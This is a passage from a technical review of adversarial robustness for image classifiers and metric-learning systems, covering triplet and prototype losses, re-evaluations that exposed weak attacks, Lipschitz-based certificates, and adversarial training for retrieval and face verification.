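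The angular margin, the part most like a triplet loss, contributed little in plain adversarial training. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, normalising both the features and the weights gave 58.95% accuracy, and the margin added 0.4 points. With TRADES, the margin added about 2 points. With logit pairing, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy by 5.4 points under ordinary PGD but lowered it by 0.9 under the feature attack. On ImageNet the reported gains reach 8 points, from 32.13% to 40.22% for a ResNet-50, but they were measured under ordinary PGD, which proved misleading on CIFAR-10.

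### Changes that should alter the label

Every method so far teaches a network to ignore small changes, but a small change can sometimes turn one object into another. For example, a few altered strokes may turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. In an invariance attack, the attacker makes such a change and the network keeps its old answer, which is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that training against ordinary attacks can make networks more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

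Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tested whether triplet losses could help against both kinds of attack. They used TLA's angular distance on MNIST, with a clean anchor and an attacked positive, and averaged three runs. Adversarial training alone classified 85.67% of the invariance examples correctly. Adding a triplet term to hold ordinary attacked images near their class lowered this to 82.49%. Adding a second triplet term, with invariance examples as positives, raised it to 87.80%.

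The experiment can't show that the network resists both kinds of attack, because its ordinary attack, single-step FGSM, was too weak. FGSM lowered the baseline's accuracy only from 99.02% to 98.95%, and almost any network would look robust against it. The 3.2-point drop is still a useful warning about triplet losses, although the paper calls its results preliminary and reports no spread across the three runs.

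### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods keep adversarial training and change what happens around the final layer. Singh and colleagues' method finds, for each attacked image, the nearest example of another class and then modifies the image's vector of class scores $z$ before computing the loss. They describe this as removing the projection onto the neighbour $z_j$, but their formula is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\frac{\langle z,z_j\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z = \Big(1-\lambda\frac{\langle z,z_j\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\Big)z.$$

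This only rescales $z$. Take $z = (4,2)$, a neighbour $z_j = (2,4)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The factor is $1 - 0.5\times16/20 = 0.6$, so the result is $(2.4, 1.2)$, which points in the same direction as $z$. Subtracting half the projection onto the neighbour would give $(3.2, 0.4)$. Rescaling narrows the lead of the first class from 2 to 1.2 and so increases the loss, while subtracting the projection would widen the lead to 2.8 and reduce the loss. The method as written is better understood as requiring the network to be more confident when an image resembles its nearest wrong-class neighbour.

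Singh and colleagues also prove that the correction shrinks the final layer's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast its output can change. But the scaling factor differs from image to image, and choosing a neighbour from another class requires the image's true label, which is unavailable once the network is in use. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover the network an attacker would face. Singh and colleagues describe their results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets as competitive with leading forms of adversarial training.

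Kai Wang argues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that triplet defences reshape the features but leave the decision rule mostly unchanged. He instead assigns an image to the class whose prototype, a representative feature vector, is nearest in Euclidean distance. If an attack shifts the features $z$ by $\delta_z$, the score $z\cdot w$ of an ordinary linear layer changes by a fraction $|\delta_z\cdot w|/|z\cdot w|$ of its value. The distance to a prototype $w$ changes by a fraction of at most $\|\delta_z\|/\|z-w\|$. Wang shows that the first fraction is usually larger when there are many features, and concludes that linear layers are more sensitive to attack.

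The argument has a gap, because a decision depends on the differences between class scores and not on the relative change in each. A wrong class's score may start near zero and change by a huge fraction without coming close to the right class's score. Moreover, expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|z-w_i\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot w_i + \|w_i\|^2.$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest fixed prototype is equivalent to using a linear layer with weights $w_i$ and biases $-\|w_i\|^2/2$. Any difference in robustness must come from how the features and prototypes were trained, or from one version being harder for the attack to optimise against.

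Wang's full method avoids this equivalence by mixing fixed prototypes with others computed from the network's predictions on the current batch. He adds it to networks that are already adversarially trained, fine-tunes only the classifier, and reports further gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the batch prototypes depend on which class the network ranks first, and that choice can flip abruptly and has no useful gradient. Wang acknowledges that ordinary attacks would overstate the system's robustness, so he combines AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute models, including the original network with its linear layer. This is a much harder test than PGD alone, but attacks on substitutes can miss weaknesses that exist only in the full system. The gains still need to be confirmed with an attack that someone else designs against the full system.

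## Do well-separated classes resist attack without training on attacked images?

Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. A faster alternative would be to get robustness from clean images alone. If training packs each class into a small region of the representation and keeps the regions far apart, an attacker should have to move an image's features a long way to change its predicted label. Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld argue in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (2018) that scattered classes leave low-probability "pockets" between them where adversarial examples can lie, and that compact classes leave fewer.

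On CIFAR-10, well-separated classes have shown little resistance to attack without training on attacked images. Three losses that separate classes did well in their first tests, but almost none of that robustness survived better attacks. Separation is not enough because a small change to an image may move its features as far as the distance between classes.

### Three losses for compact classes

Centre loss comes from face recognition. It keeps a centre $c_y$ for each class $y$, which follows that class's features during training, and adds the squared distance to that centre to the usual cross-entropy:

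$$-\log p_y + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|g(x)-c_y\|_2^2 .$$

Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. The second term only makes classes compact. It would be zero if the encoder sent every image to the same point, so the cross-entropy term alone must separate the classes.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, added a term that pushes classes apart. Each of the $k$ classes has a trainable prototype $w_j$, and the prototype loss for one image is

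$$\|g(x)-w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|g(x)-w_j\|_2+\|w_y-w_j\|_2\Big).$$

The loss falls as the features move closer to their own prototype and farther from the others, and as the prototypes move away from each other. For example, with two classes whose prototypes are 5 apart, an image at distance 1 from its own prototype and 5 from the other has a loss of $1-(5+5)=-9$. Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy and apply it at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet, using small side branches to read out the intermediate features. In their tests, accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss at the last feature layer only and 27.2% with it at all three depths.

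The third loss is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Tianyu Pang also led the later work on hypersphere embedding. Here the centres $\mu_j$ are fixed before training begins, and the loss drops cross-entropy altogether:

$$\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

All centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and are spread out so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every pair of centres is 14.9 apart. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

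Pang and colleagues had a further reason for wanting compact classes. Earlier theory suggested that robust learning needs far more training images than ordinary learning. They could not add images, but they could make the existing ones denser in feature space, so that each would have many neighbours of its own class. They show that cross-entropy works against this, because it depends only on the differences between class scores and can keep falling as the features spread outwards. One weakness in this argument is that a dense cluster of clean features gives a classifier many examples near the centre, but an attacked image may land far from it.

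### How much protection a margin gives

A short derivation shows what is missing. Suppose the features of an image $x$ are closer to the right centre than to the nearest wrong one by a margin $m$. Suppose also that the encoder stretches changes to the input by at most a factor $L$, its Lipschitz constant:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\| .$$

A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The distance to the right centre can grow by no more than that, and the distance to any wrong centre can shrink by no more than that. The margin after the attack is therefore at least $m-2L\|\delta\|$, and the label cannot change as long as

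$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{2L}.$$

With $m=4$ and $L=100$, the safe radius is $4/200=0.02$. If $L$ measures the response to changes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, that is about 5/255, less than the usual budget of 8/255. Multiplying all the features and centres by ten puts the classes ten times further apart, so $m=40$. But every change to the image then moves the features ten times as far, so $L=1000$ and the safe radius is still 0.02. Both Agarwal and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues plot the tight, widely spaced clusters that their losses produce. Such plots are little evidence of robustness unless they also show how far an attack moves the features.

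This rescaling even lowers the prototype loss as written. In the two-class example, multiplying the distances by ten changes the loss from −9 to −90 without improving robustness. In practice, the cross-entropy term and the training procedure limit this rescaling, but the formula does not favor greater robustness over a larger scale.

Mustafa and colleagues come close to stating the missing condition. In their second proposition, they define $\lambda$ as the furthest that an attack within the budget can move an image's features, and state that a margin above $2\lambda$ guarantees robustness. Since $\lambda$ is at most $L\epsilon$, this is the same idea as the derivation above. But no term in their loss limits $\lambda$, so training can increase it along with the margin.

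Fixed centres remove the problem of scale. The margin cannot exceed the distance between two centres, so $m$ is at most 14.9 with the Max-Mahalanobis centres. An image whose features lie exactly on their centre is then safe at 8/255 if $L$ is below about 238. But the loss does not limit $L$, because it depends only on where the encoder maps the training images. An encoder could map each training image to its centre and a barely altered copy to a different centre, and still have a loss of zero.

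A safe encoder may well exist. If the largest pixel difference between the most similar horse and deer photographs were 0.2, mapping them to their two centres would require an $L$ of only about 75 between them. But training on clean images alone does not favour that encoder over a much steeper one. Adversarial training does, because it raises the loss wherever the attack finds that the output changes too fast.

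### First results and re-tests

Agarwal and colleagues trained five networks of each type on clean images. On CIFAR-10, centre loss raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.8% to 29.3% under PGD, and from 0% to 59.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A DenseNet with the same loss reached 23.9% under PGD but only 0.2% under Carlini–Wagner. If compact classes had defeated Carlini–Wagner on the ResNet, they should also have helped the DenseNet, so the attack on the ResNet probably failed for some other reason. On MNIST, centre loss raised accuracy by 20 points under single-step FGSM, but accuracy under PGD stayed below 0.1%. The paper gives no perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, so its scores are hard to compare with others.

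Pang and colleagues tested centre loss against their own method under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255. Accuracy was 4.3% with centre loss and 3.6% with cross-entropy alone. When the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, both networks scored 1% or less. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the moving centres, because the network has to balance compactness against separation throughout training.

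Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test networks trained with the other two losses. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly at 8/255 in their tests, next to the figure originally reported.

| Network | Clean | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
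| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Max-Mahalanobis, adversarially trained | 80.89 | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |

According to the appendix to AutoAttack, the original teams had publicly released all three networks. The plain Max-Mahalanobis network is a 110-layer ResNet, and its reported score matches the original paper's result for untargeted 50-step PGD. The adversarially trained one is a 32-layer ResNet. Its reported score also matches the paper, but its clean accuracy is about a point below the paper's 81.8%.

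It is less clear whether the prototype network was trained on attacked images. It is a 110-layer ResNet, but neither its clean accuracy nor its reported robustness matches any CIFAR-10 network in the paper by Mustafa and colleagues. Their network trained only on clean images scored between 27.2% and 37.3% under the multi-step attacks, while their networks trained partly on attacked images scored at least 42.5%. The prototype network's reported 32.32% falls in the lower range, which suggests that it was trained only on clean images, but neither paper confirms this. If the released network was trained on attacked images, its score of 0.28% is an even worse result for the method.

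### Why the first attacks failed

The two defences weakened PGD in different ways. Croce and Hein ran it on both networks with 100 steps, five restarts and several combinations of loss and step size. For the prototype network, the step size mattered most. With cross-entropy, PGD left 17.0% of images correctly classified when it used steps of $\epsilon/10$, but only 4.4% with steps of $2\epsilon$. Changing the loss made little difference. With such large steps, PGD resembles a random search guided by the gradient, and Croce and Hein take its success as a sign that the defence makes the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

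Mustafa and colleagues had also used steps of $\epsilon/10$, but only ten of them. Ten steps can change a pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ in total. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed range, which runs from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ around the original value, so a pixel that starts at $-\epsilon$ and needs to increase can only get back to its original value.

The plain Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy under attack depended heavily on which loss the attack maximised. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the network still classified about 86% of the images correctly at every step size. When PGD instead maximised Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score, accuracy fell below 2%.

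*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) traced the failure to the network's scores. Each class's score comes from the distance between the features and that class's centre, with the sign reversed. For a typical image, the largest score was near 0 and the others were near −200. With gaps that large, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, as it did for the Atzmon network.

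Dividing the scores by a large constant should have fixed the problem, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. The arrangement of the centres probably explains part of the remaining difficulty. As with hypersphere embedding, cross-entropy can push towards all nine wrong classes at once. From an image's own centre, those pushes combine into one towards the origin, which is 10 away. The boundary with any single wrong class is only about 7.5 away, so an attack that targets one class has less distance to cover.

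Tramèr and colleagues took that route. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, their attack minimises

$$\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_i\|_2^2 ,$$

which simply pulls the features towards that class's centre. The attack counts as successful if any of the targets works. At a budget of 0.031 it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. They ended with a question for readers, whether PGD with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss would also bring accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein's results answer it: it does.

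### The authors' case

Both teams had looked for gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues found that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, that white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and that accuracy fell to zero when they removed the perturbation budget. They also ran PGD on the full training loss, including the prototypes, which lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%. These checks are sensible, but passing them shows only that the attack works to some extent. A weak multi-step attack can still beat single-step FGSM, and white-box attacks could easily beat transfer attacks here, since images made on a standard VGG-19 network left one version of the defence at 88.8% accuracy.

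Pang and colleagues did test the Max-Mahalanobis defence with adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues write that they did not. The main results use attacks built on the defence's own loss, and the targeted version pulls the features towards a wrong class's centre, as the attack that later succeeded does. After 50 steps of the targeted attack, the 110-layer network still classified 34.4% of images correctly. The most likely reason the later attack did better is that it tried every wrong class, whereas the original paper describes one target label for each attack. If an attack with one target fails on about a third of the images, trying all nine targets can leave very few correctly classified.

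Their untargeted attack had a deeper fault, since it only maximised the distance from the correct class centre. If an image's features start at that centre and the attack doubles their length, they move 10 units, which is more than the distance to the nearest boundary. But the other centres are then 23 units away, so the label doesn't change. The loss therefore doesn't meet Tramèr and colleagues' recommendation that a higher value should always mean a stronger attack.

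The same fault undermines the evidence from gradient-free attacks. Pang and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and increased the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192. Accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% under ten-step PGD, and they concluded that the gradients were sound. However, both attacks maximised the same distance, so their agreement shows that the gradient of that loss was accurate, not that it was the right loss to attack.

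Some of their results still hold. On test images with random noise added, the Max-Mahalanobis network scored 69.3% and the cross-entropy network 52.0%. A better attack cannot overturn this comparison, because it doesn't depend on a search for the worst case. Compact classes may therefore help against accidental corruption without protecting against deliberate attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the teams behind all thirteen defences they broke. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other, which the paper does not name, did not answer the first message. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that breaking a defence does not prove its idea worthless, since another version might work.

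### Adding attacked images

The adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis network kept much of its robustness, which fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, close to the 44.04% of Madry's network. Madry's is a much larger wide ResNet, so the centre loss might help explain why the small network nearly matched it. But a ResNet-18 that used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training and no special loss scored 43.21% in the same evaluation.

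In the closest comparison, Pang and colleagues adversarially trained the same 32-layer architecture with each loss. With untargeted attacks in training, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 53.9% for cross-entropy and 55.0% for the Max-Mahalanobis loss. AutoAttack later lowered the Max-Mahalanobis figure by 11.5 points, but Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy network, so the 1.1-point advantage could easily have been an artefact of the PGD attack. Most of the robustness left in the Max-Mahalanobis network probably comes from training on attacked images.

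Two results also suggest that the centre loss still hampered the attacks. Among networks trained on targeted attacks, doubling the attack budget to 16/255 cut the cross-entropy network's accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0%, but the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%, much less than it should with twice the budget. In the re-test of the network trained on untargeted attacks, the cross-entropy and DLR versions of the same search differed by 13.6 points, compared with half a point on Madry's network.

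Mustafa and colleagues similarly combined class separation with training on attacked images, which raised accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 46.7%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90.5% to 91.9%, although adversarial training normally lowers it. This may be because the attacks used in training were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a network trained on weak attacks does not resist strong ones. TLA, which also uses distances between classes, kept a 3.4-point gain under AutoAttack, but it used attacked images throughout training.

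### Limiting the stretch

Another defence, based on the formula $m/(2L)$, is to design the network so that $L$ has a known upper limit. Parseval networks, which Mustafa and colleagues list among earlier defences, restrict the Lipschitz constant of every layer. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a linear layer can stretch a change by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. $L$ for the whole encoder is therefore at most the product of its layers' limits. For example, three layers with limits of 4, 5 and 5 give $L\le100$.

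If every layer has a limit of 1, then $L\le1$, and one pass through the network is enough to compute a certificate for each image. An image with a margin of 1 keeps its label under every change with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.5, including changes found by adaptive attacks. Multiplying the features by ten would break the limit on $L$. The losses described above would then be useful, since any increase in an image's margin would enlarge its certified radius.

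Singh and colleagues' proof about the final layer cannot provide a certificate of this kind, because the limit has to cover the whole encoder. A final layer that barely amplifies changes helps little if the earlier layers can amplify them a hundredfold.

The certified radius can also be far too small. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies the same two by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true stretch is 1. But each layer's limit is 10, so the product of the limits is 100, and the certified radius is a hundred times smaller than it could be. Keeping every layer's limit at or below 1 avoids such large overestimates of the stretch, but it restricts what the network can learn. Two photographs that differ only slightly must then have similar features, even if one shows a cat and the other a dog.

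An $\ell_2$ certificate is also poorly suited to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$. Under a limit of $L=1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, covering the full $\ell_\infty$ budget would take a margin of about 3.5, compared with 1 for the usual $\ell_2$ budget. A network can instead be designed around the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

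The success of other provable defences depends on the task. The most robust network Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, was trained for provable guarantees. It scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. In 2020 they judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

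## How are systems that compare images by distance attacked and defended?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Many image systems cannot work that way, because the people or objects they meet in use do not appear in the training data. They drop the downstream classifier $h$, keep the encoder $g$, and compare two images by the distance between their representations:

$$d(x,x')=\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 .$$

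Representations usually have length 1, so distances range from 0 to 2. Face verification accepts two photographs as the same person if their distance is below a threshold. Image retrieval ranks a collection of images, the gallery, by distance from a query image. Person re-identification is retrieval applied to pedestrians, with the query from one camera and the gallery from others. Training encoders for these tasks is called deep metric learning. The triplet loss, which TLA adds to cross-entropy, is often the only training loss.

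### Pushing away and pulling closer

An attacker can push an image away from its true matches to avoid recognition, or pull it towards a chosen wrong match to impersonate somebody. Suppose a face system treats two photographs as the same person if they are less than 1.0 apart. If two photographs of the attacker are 0.6 apart, avoiding recognition means adding at least 0.4 to that distance. If the attacker's face is 1.3 from the victim's, impersonation means removing more than 0.3, and the attacker has to move the representation towards the victim's in particular.

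The simplest pushing attack maximises

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2^2$$

within the perturbation budget. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses this attack on retrieval with image-text encoders, and points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the gallery. Somebody could use it to stop an attribution service from finding the original of a copied picture. The gradient is zero at $\delta=0$, where the distance is at its minimum, so the attack has to start from a small random change.

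An attacker may also alter gallery images, for example to move a product up or down in other people's search results. Some systems have no fixed gallery and instead sort unlabelled images into clusters. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) argues that clustering is harder to defend because the attacker can alter both images in a comparison. If an attack can move any representation by at most $r$, altering one image changes its distance to another by at most $r$, but altering both can change that distance by up to $2r$.

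### How to score a ranking under attack

The usual measure for retrieval is recall at 1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour among the other test images belongs to the same class. On CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs in which each of 200 bird species is a class, developers normally train on the first 100 species and test on the rest. For face verification, evaluators set the distance threshold so that the system wrongly accepts, say, 1% of clean pairs of different people. They then attack one photograph in each pair of the same person and count how many of these pairs the system still accepts.

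AutoAttack's gradient attacks need class scores and do not apply directly to these systems, so researchers have built other tests. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) uses the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), which Zhou and other colleagues introduced in 2021. ERS combines the results of nine white-box attacks, and a higher score is better. Four of the attacks move chosen images to the top or bottom of a ranking by altering either the query or the images themselves. Others push an image's representation as far as possible from its original position, pull it towards an arbitrary image or the nearest wrong match, or remove the top result from the first four.

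### Which image should training attack?

In ordinary adversarial training, the loss for an image depends only on that image and its label, whereas a metric loss also depends on the other images in the pair or triplet. For example, the contrastive loss for a pair is $d(x,x_1)$ if the two images share a class and $\max\{0,\alpha-d(x,x_1)\}$ if they do not, so minimizing it pulls matching images together and pushes others at least $\alpha$ apart. The developer must therefore decide which images in the pair or triplet the attacker may change during training.

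Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, consider three answers. The most direct is to attack every image at once. If $\hat\ell_i$ is the average loss over all pairs or triplets with image $i$ as the anchor, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\ell_i(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n),$$

where every $\delta_j$ stays within the budget. This is impractical because each training step would have to perturb the whole dataset. It also conflicts with the usual practice of training on selected pairs or triplets, which metric losses need in order to learn well.

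A cheaper version attacks one member of each pair or triplet separately. For a contrastive loss $\ell_c$ it minimises the average of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell_c(x_i,\;x_j+\delta),$$

and for a triplet with the positive under attack, the average of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\big[d(x_i,x_j+\delta)-d(x_i,x_k)+\alpha\big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The attack could equally target the anchor or the negative.

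Alternatively, training can leave the metric loss alone and add a penalty for how far an attack moves each representation:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\ell_i+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}d(x_i+\delta,\,x_i)\Big].$$

This penalty limits the quantity that Mustafa and colleagues' prototype loss left uncontrolled.

In their experiments, Panum and colleagues attacked the positive to avoid changing the distances between the anchor and the negatives, since metric learning can become unstable when negatives come too close to the anchor. To save time, they used a training attack that took a single gradient step from a random start. The networks were ResNet-50s with 128 features.

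Besides CUB, the tests covered CARS196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models), Stanford Online Products (SOP, 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products on eBay), and VisualPhish (10,558 screenshots of genuine websites and phishing copies). The table gives recall at 1 in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. The attack is five-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Dataset and loss | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
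|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, contrastive | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| CUB, triplet | 59.3 | 4.0 | 53.4 | 16.9 |
| CARS196, contrastive | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| CARS196, triplet | 74.0 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 36.2 |
| SOP, contrastive | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| SOP, triplet | 69.6 | 0.2 | 64.0 | 39.3 |
| VisualPhish, contrastive | 78.2 | 35.7 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| VisualPhish, triplet | 81.9 | 20.8 | 79.1 | 54.7 |

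Training on attacked positives helps in every row, but it lowers clean recall by 1 to 6 points. The pattern is the same for networks trained and tested with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4. On SOP, the contrastive network's recall under attack rose from 2.3% to 51.6%. The two budgets are similar, since changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.9.

The absolute figures are probably too high. The budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255, and PGD took only five steps. The attack also pushes an image away from its nearest true match rather than toward a wrong one. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the image can end up nearest to another true match. Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack on the Max-Mahalanobis network had a similar fault. Panum and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack under the $\ell_2$ budget and report that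 the gains persisted.

They also compared their VisualPhish networks with VisualPhishNet, an earlier phishing detector whose developers had reported it to be robust. Under attack, VisualPhishNet's recall was 42.8%, compared with 56.7% for the robust contrastive network. Most of that gap comes from the contrastive network's higher recall on clean screenshots, because the attack lowered recall by similar amounts. VisualPhishNet lost 21 points from its clean recall of 64.0%, and the contrastive network lost 20.

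### Collapse

A stronger training attack does not always produce a more robust encoder, because it can cause collapse, in which the encoder $g$ gives every image the same representation. All distances are then zero, and no attack can change them. The triplet loss is $\max\{0,\,0-0+\gamma\}=\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. With a common margin of 0.2, this useless encoder has a lower loss than one that distinguishes images whenever the training attack keeps the second encoder's average loss above 0.2.

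Two earlier defences avoided it by not attacking the triplet loss directly. Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST) moves each of the three representations as far as possible from its original position, in any direction, so the triplet may become easier instead of harder. Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT) leaves the anchor alone and pulls the positive and the negative towards each other, so that the network learns to separate them again. ACT works poorly when the attack has too few steps to bring them together.

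Zhou and Patel instead attack the triplet directly and stop partway. They define the difficulty of a triplet, which they call hardness, as the anchor–positive distance minus the anchor–negative distance:

$$H(A,P,N)=d(A,P)-d(A,N).$$

The attack changes all three images to minimise

$$\big(\max\{0,\;H_D-H(A+\delta_a,\,P+\delta_p,\,N+\delta_n)\}\big)^2 ,$$

where $H_D$ is the chosen target difficulty. Below the target, PGD takes exactly the steps it would take to maximise the triplet loss, because the sign of the gradient is the same. Above the target the gradient is zero and the attack stops. A target of 2, the largest possible difficulty, gives full adversarial training, and a target equal to the original difficulty gives ordinary training.

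A triplet with $d(A,P)=0.6$ and $d(A,N)=0.9$ has a difficulty of $-0.3$. With a margin of 0.2, its loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from it. An attack with a target difficulty of $-0.1$ might stop once the distances reach 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a loss of $-0.1+0.2=0.1$. An attack without a target might continue until the distances were 1.0 and 0.5. The loss would then be 0.7, far above the loss of 0.2 that a collapsed encoder gets.

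This arithmetic helps explain which targets work. A difficulty between $-0.2$ and 0 gives a loss between 0 and 0.2, which never exceeds the loss of a collapsed network. Zhou and Patel found by experiment that targets should stay in this range. On CUB, a constant target of $-0.1$ trained a usable network, but with a constant target of 0, clean recall at 1 fell to 0.8%, about the level of random guessing. The loss threshold doesn't explain every collapse, since training also collapsed with some combinations of triplet selection and target whose average target was below zero at the start of training.

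Their preferred target changes during training:

$$H_D=-\gamma\cdot\frac{\min(\gamma,\;\ell_{t-1})}{\gamma},$$

where $\ell_{t-1}$ is the loss at the previous step. While the loss is 0.2 or more, the target is $-0.2$ and the attacks are mild. When the loss has dropped to 0.1, the target rises to $-0.1$. The encoder can thus learn to arrange clean images before it faces harder attacks. An optional second loss, the intra-class structure term, asks a clean anchor to be closer to its own attacked version than to the positive.

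### What controlled difficulty gains

Zhou and Patel trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255. In the table, "cost" is the number of forward and backward passes per training step, which is the number of attack steps plus one. Each dataset's entry gives clean recall at 1 in per cent, then the ERS.

| Training method | Cost | CUB | CARS196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
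| EST | 9 | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| ACT | 9 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
| ACT | 33 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
| Controlled difficulty | 9 | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| Same, with intra-class term | 9 | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |
| Same, with intra-class term | 33 | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |

On CARS196 and SOP, controlled difficulty beats ACT on both robustness and clean recall with about a quarter of the computation. On CUB, it is slightly less robust with 9 passes than ACT is with 33, but its clean recall is more than 10 points higher.

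Part of the difference in recall comes from how the methods choose triplets. The ACT networks in the table trained on random triplets, and the new method on "softhard" ones, which favour difficult positives and negatives. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that this choice accounts for much of their method's high clean recall. With softhard triplets on CUB, ACT at 33 passes reached 39.4% recall and an ERS of 24.2. The new method at 9 passes had slightly lower recall, 38.0%, but a much higher ERS of 32.4, so controlling the difficulty seems to help apart from the choice of triplets.

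The ERS can't be interpreted alone, because a collapsed network resists several of its attacks perfectly. The network with 0.8% clean recall had an ERS of 29.7, only 1.6 points below ACT's 31.3 at 9 passes. The intra-class term also moves the network partway towards collapse. On CUB, an attack that pulled two arbitrary images together raised their cosine similarity to 0.57 without the term and to 0.81 with it.

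Even the better networks remain easy to attack. At 9 passes on CUB, controlled difficulty without the extra term kept only 16.8% recall at 1 against the attack that pushes a query's representation as far as possible. Against the attack that removes the top result from the first four, it scored 1.4%, compared with 43.0% on SOP. All the attacks in the ERS use gradients. Zhou and Patel argue that adversarial training does not mask gradients, so gradient-free attacks should do no better, but they do not test this with the ERS.

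### A guaranteed radius for nearest neighbours

For one simple kind of metric, it is possible to compute how large a change an attacker needs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, study nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the majority label of the $K$ closest training examples. They measure closeness with a Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_M(x,x')=(x-x')^{\top}M(x-x'),\qquad M=G^{\top}G .$$

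This is the squared Euclidean distance after multiplying both inputs by the matrix $G$. The encoder is therefore linear, and only $G$ is trained.

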